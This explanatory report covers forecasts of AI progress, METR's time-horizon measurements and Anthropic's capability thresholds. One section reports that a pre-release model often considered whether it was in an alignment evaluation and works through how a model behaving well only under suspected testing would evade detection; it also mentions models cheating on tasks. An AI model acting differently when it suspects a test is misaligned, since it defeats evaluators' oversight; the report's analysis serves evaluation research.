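A related study asked directly how much of the disagreement about AI comes from its pace. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the American economy overall, then under each of the three scenarios, and stated how likely they thought each scenario was. (This study therefore has the direct probabilities that LEAP's first survey lacked.)

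An economist's overall growth forecast is the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the probabilities they assign, so two economists can differ because they assign different probabilities or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. Suppose both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. If both expect 4% under rapid progress but one gives it a 20% chance and the other 60%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%. If they agree on a 40% chance but expect 3% and 7% growth under rapid progress, their forecasts are 2.4% and 4%. Watching AI progress would settle the first disagreement, but the second would remain until the effects reached the economy.

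Karger and colleagues found that economists and other experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI. They contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's view that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Differences between the five groups were small compared with differences within each group, so the disagreement isn't just between economists and the AI industry.

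Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but the overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected 3.5% growth and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs. Forecasts varied much more under rapid progress than they did overall.

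LEAP's survey of June and July 2026 found a similarly long tail. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Forecasters doubted that even such growth would make people more satisfied with their lives.

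Evidence that AI is progressing rapidly could make economic forecasts less certain. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The economist expects 2% growth with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points under ordinary progress, and 4% growth with a standard deviation of 2 points under rapid progress. The overall standard deviation is about 1.3 points. If it becomes clear that progress is rapid, the standard deviation of the growth forecast rises to 2 points, even though the economist is no longer uncertain about the pace of progress.

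## One-year forecasts and measurements of current models

Forecasting the coming year should be much easier than forecasting 2050, because forecasters can extend recent trends and there is little time for surprises. Determining what a finished model can do today should be easier still, since people can test it.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

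The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
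| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two of the benchmark medians were almost exactly right, and the other three missed by 7 to 20 percentage points. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the errors offset each other when Epoch AI combined the answers.

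The forecasts of AI's effects were less accurate. Revenue was nearly double its median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its own. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, which is at the high end of the growth many forecasters assumed, would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

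About 78% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. The share was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public concern. The OSWorld share may be slightly too high because Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. This is weak evidence of skill because there were only seven questions, and fewer than half the respondents gave usable intervals. Well-calibrated intervals can also be wide, and forecasters seem to have been quite uncertain about OSWorld, for example.

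Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted results on the AI research benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy didn't show whose long-range view was better.

Some of the results were uncertain. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, but the best score Epoch AI recorded for it was 18.7%.

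### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026. One was for the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours.

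METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, as later corrected, was about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). No model had reached 24 hours yet, but even at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 35 hours by December. At the faster pace METR had measured since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it would grow to about 130 hours.

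In November, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week on a new set of tasks. If that means roughly 40 hours, the January forecast was too low but almost within its range, and the March guess may have been an overcorrection. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed and newer models may do better.

In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters' comments then made that seem a little high to her. By March it seemed about right again, although she had less evidence than in January that full automation was still far away. For the first time, she saw no "solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule it out.

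AI Digest has also run a survey of forecasts for 2026. Nobody can score it until the year ends, but it should then show whether forecasters gave wider ranges for revenue after the previous year's forecasts missed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks that can be scored automatically, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which for one hour and four hours is two hours. If it has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

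Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR checks for runs in which the model cheated and corrects their scores. It then fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the set.

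The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With these values, the curve also predicts a 30% chance of success on a 48-hour task, even if the task set has no task that long.

To get an interval, METR draws families of similar tasks at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from those families and attempts from those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set.

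A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

Suppose a set has only five very long tasks, and a model solves three of them. If METR draws five of these tasks at random with repeats, there is an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that the model solved every task drawn. Such a sample includes no very long task that the model failed, so the fitted curve may put the horizon far beyond the longest task. If the model had solved 30 of 50 very long tasks, a sample without failures would almost never occur. The lower limit is more certain, because the many shorter tasks the model solved rule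 out a very short horizon.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table compares intervals before and after the change.

| Model and measurement | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version), new tasks | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 5.3 min | 4.3 |
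| GPT-5, new tasks | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 6 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 19 h | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 9 h | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 92 h | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 61 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 46.5 h | 6.5 |

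The new tasks let METR measure an existing model, Opus 4.5, more precisely. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the width of the interval halved. But three weeks later, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval wider than the old one for Opus 4.5, both in hours and proportionally.

The two measures of width can give opposite impressions. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, measured on the new tasks, the interval became about a hundred times as wide in hours, but the ratio of its limits was 4.3 for both. The ratio then rose sharply with Opus 4.6 because the model could do so many of the tasks. (This is called *saturation*, when a test becomes too easy to tell strong models apart.)

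METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 because its calculations contained a mistake. The fitting method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models.

The corrected interval for Opus 4.6 still spans a twelvefold range, or about 3.6 doublings. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the interval covers 11 to 16 months of progress.

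The interval for Claude Mythos Preview is narrower, but not necessarily because METR knew more about it. When METR added the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, and none took more than 30 hours. Resampling the same tasks can't show how a model would do on longer ones, so an upper limit of 55, 66 or 98 hours depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

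### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, although those times are often rough. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times.

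METR probably also overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks it lists as longest. A rough correction would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, corrects in the opposite direction by counting people who failed, whom METR's averages leave out. This raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall.

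In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because an error that doubles every model's horizon does not change the growth rate. The estimate could still be wrong if the people timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about the rate of progress on these tasks but unsure how long a task any given model can complete.

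Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In an experiment described in its note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Across reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The LEAP panel forecast the 80% horizon, so METR's choice of method could determine which panelists turn out to be right.

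A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores seemed legitimate.

Equal ratios of time may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' successes and failures, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold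 increases. This also makes the proportional widths of uncertainty intervals hard to compare across that range. At GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes, even a small uncertainty about ability becomes a large uncertainty about time.

The intervals are also a poor guide to other types of work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and put GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 8.6 to 24.1. METR's interval for the same model ends at 8 hours, so the two don't overlap. Both can be correct because they measure different work, but neither shows how GPT-5 would do on a third set of tasks.

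### Harder tests and real work

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, but most of the human completion times for the new tasks were estimates. Longer tasks can prevent saturation, but having several experts spend a week or more on each one is expensive.

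Time horizons may also be harder to interpret for very long tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra points out that many projects lasting months can similarly be split into shorter pieces. If AI can both split up a project and do each piece, its measured horizon might jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

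The new set included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR might use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The best, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Having so few tasks of this type makes it hard to predict when models will do them well.

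Epoch AI tried six models on its own employees' work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, models managed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The extrapolation adds uncertainty because it starts from scores on Epoch AI's index. The tasks employees give to AI also may not be typical of their work. The gap may therefore be much smaller than Naam calculates, but Hong's results and OpenAI's own report support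 the claim that a gap exists. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing since June. If so, METR's original type of task is becoming less informative about real work.

METR has also started to rely more on evidence from developers. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this.

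### Models that suspect a test

More tasks and better measurements of how long tasks take people can reduce all these uncertainties, but they don't help much if a model acts differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

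Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of ordinary situations but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it took 100 tests without suspecting any of them, its chance of behaving well in all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If it suspected 96 of them, only the other four would show how it normally behaves, and its chance of a perfect record would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

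The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those cases, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. If it suspects a test just as often in real use, its behaviour there may also match its behaviour in tests. Evaluators would need to know how often the suspicion arises outside tests and how much it affects the model's behaviour.

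They could also run more scenarios. In the example, they would need more than 700 to have a 95% chance of catching the harmful behaviour. Even then, the few scenarios that don't arouse suspicion may be very different from the situations where the model could do the most harm.

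## Anthropic's capability thresholds as go/no-go decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when their tests leave room for doubt. Anthropic has published rules for this decision since September 2023. It has since applied them to models that were close to having the capabilities it was worried about, so its record shows whether a threshold becomes easier to judge as models approach it.

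### The original policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the original idea as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company would define dangerous abilities in advance and test its models for them. If a model had one, the company would require stricter safeguards before going on. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to work out the details once it better understood more capable models.

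The plan therefore relied on uncertainty shrinking in time. Anthropic also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Measurement problems appeared within a year. The first version of the policy included a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling took a model over a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing the work.

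### The biology threshold

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the biology threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

The decision to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 was fairly easy because they had only modest downsides. If the model was harmless, Anthropic would have spent some money and blocked some legitimate questions. Anthropic could decide without knowing whether the model was dangerous, because it only had to determine whether it could still show that the model wasn't dangerous.

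In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high, because the tests mostly measure knowledge, and making a weapon also takes practical skill.

A test can stop being useful as models improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and every dangerous model passes the test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 53%. If 95% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 10.5%. A fail would still rule out danger, but by then hardly any models would fail.

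### The trial with 153 novices

Better evidence has to come from watching people try laboratory work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI models had no safety classifiers, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

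The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. Forecasters overestimated AI's effect here, though they have underestimated AI in many other cases. They were predicting what people would achieve with AI, which depends on the people as well as the model. Participants with AI lost some of their confidence in it over the eight weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

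However, the trial could not rule out that AI helped. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

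Even a precise result might not have settled whether a model was over the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the lower biology threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't give a number for "significantly". For the three core tasks, the pooled estimate was a 1.3-fold improvement, which would mean about nine successes per 100 novices instead of seven. Whether that is significant depends on how many people would try and what they could do with a partial success. The trial didn't include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project.

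The results were also soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants used it only briefly. By the time Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, citing an "extensive wet-lab trial" it had supported, probably this one.

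Anthropic has since treated its models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's system card (September 2026). The open question is now whether they have reached a higher threshold, for new types of weapon. Under the current policy, a model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a weapon at least as deadly as Covid-19. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

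This higher threshold is even harder to test than the lower one. Researchers could ask novices to make a harmless virus, but they could not ethically ask expert teams to develop a new weapon. Anthropic therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

### When AI does AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research, because such automation could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for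 every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. Anthropic was probably right to release the model, but it decided before the best supporting evidence was available.

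Anthropic has since redefined the threshold. A company now reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

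The February version did not make clear whether the doubling referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic settled on AI progress. The difference is large, as an example in the policy helps show. Suppose growth in computing power triples a model's effective scale each year, and better algorithms triple it again, for a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means a ninefold increase every six months, or 81-fold in a year. If computing power still contributes only a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, or 3³, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

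Researchers' productivity has to rise even more, because they also need computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by only about 1.2. Because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold.

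### Just under two, or about two

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

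METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

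The public version's description of 1.97 as "less than two" was accurate but misleading. The difference from two is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, so readers would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was. METR's criticism of the wording seems fair.

METR also made its own estimate over 11 weeks at Anthropic. It examined results from released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Its main measure was a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated growth to be 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

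The threshold of two lies inside that interval. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 40 to 55% chance of being above two, depending on how the curve is fitted. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

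Even people who accept a factor of two could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, concluded that it had. But Anthropic's definition requires progress to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the rate that would have occurred without AI. METR tentatively attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. The actual rate would then be only about 1.7 times the rate without AI, so on a strict reading, METR's central figures fall short of the threshold.

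Outsiders can't resolve this from public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Access to it would have reduced outsiders' uncertainty, but METR had access and still could not give a firm answer.

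Greenblatt, like the AI Futures Project's forecasters, had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its planned stock-market listing. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

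The day before, Anthropic had published a system card judging that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model, while a company can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling.

It makes sense to count expectations because benchmarks only show an acceleration after the research behind it has happened. If Anthropic waited until the measured factor was clearly above two, the faster research would already have produced more capable models. But expectations are harder to check than measurements. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. If progress slows, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether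 the forecast was unreasonable or just unlucky.

Anthropic therefore didn't need uncertainty about the current speed-up to narrow before it decided. It switched from judging what its models had done to judging what it thought they would soon do and, as with biology in 2025, acted before it was sure.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

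Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder, AI might be contributing a lot just by keeping progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu's remark is hard to reconcile with the October explanation of why Argon did so well. For the period it covers, the October report is better evidence because it includes measurements. It also fits Naam's finding that AI could reliably complete only short tasks in real work at Google.

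Anthropic and Google each measure progress with their own index, against their own past. A regulator that applied the same threshold to both could therefore reach different decisions even if AI was helping them equally. Anthropic may also be getting more out of AI than Google is.

### What version 3 changed

In the first two versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

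For AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states could not use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that their models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, and systematically check how its models behave. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one version of that goal, for biological and chemical weapons, as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. This is an achievement, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

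Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Outside experts must review a heavily redacted report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. It is unclear whether the November announcement triggers this requirement, since Anthropic has not named any current model as having crossed that threshold.

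Reaching the AI research threshold therefore leads to more security work, monitoring and disclosure, but doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic remains free to pause, and wrote in November that it was still evaluating the implications of its decision.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Governments had moved slowly, and ambiguous test results had made it harder to persuade them to do more. One company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strongest level of protection against theft by leading state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy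 to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

Critics accuse Anthropic of using the ambiguity to loosen its commitments. The timing gives them some support, because version 3 came out two weeks after Anthropic admitted that the AI research threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to continue. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's first filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

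Ambiguous test results are not a good reason for weaker commitments. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied safeguards whenever it could not rule out danger, and by its own account this worked at a reasonable cost. The stronger arguments for version 3 are about competition and feasibility, and they would apply even if every test gave a clear answer. Anthropic was at least open about this, and it kept its ASL-3 protections. But outsiders have little assurance about what a company will do at a threshold if it can rewrite its rules as it gets close.

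Version 3 includes a commitment to delay development, but with a condition that is hard to meet. Anthropic must delay as needed if it has developed or is about to develop a model over the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, this commitment does not require it to wait, whereas doubt about a model was enough to require safeguards in May 2025.

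## What staged approval should assume if uncertainty stays wide

Anthropic's tests became less informative as its models approached its thresholds. If other developers and regulators have the same problem, they will often have to approve or refuse an AI system while the evidence is unclear. Staged approval divides development into steps separated by decision gates, where work stops until someone decides whether it may continue. Its supporters usually assume that the people deciding will know more at each gate than at the last. Economists have worked out how much a gate is worth when this assumption holds and what happens when it doesn't.

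### When waiting is worth something

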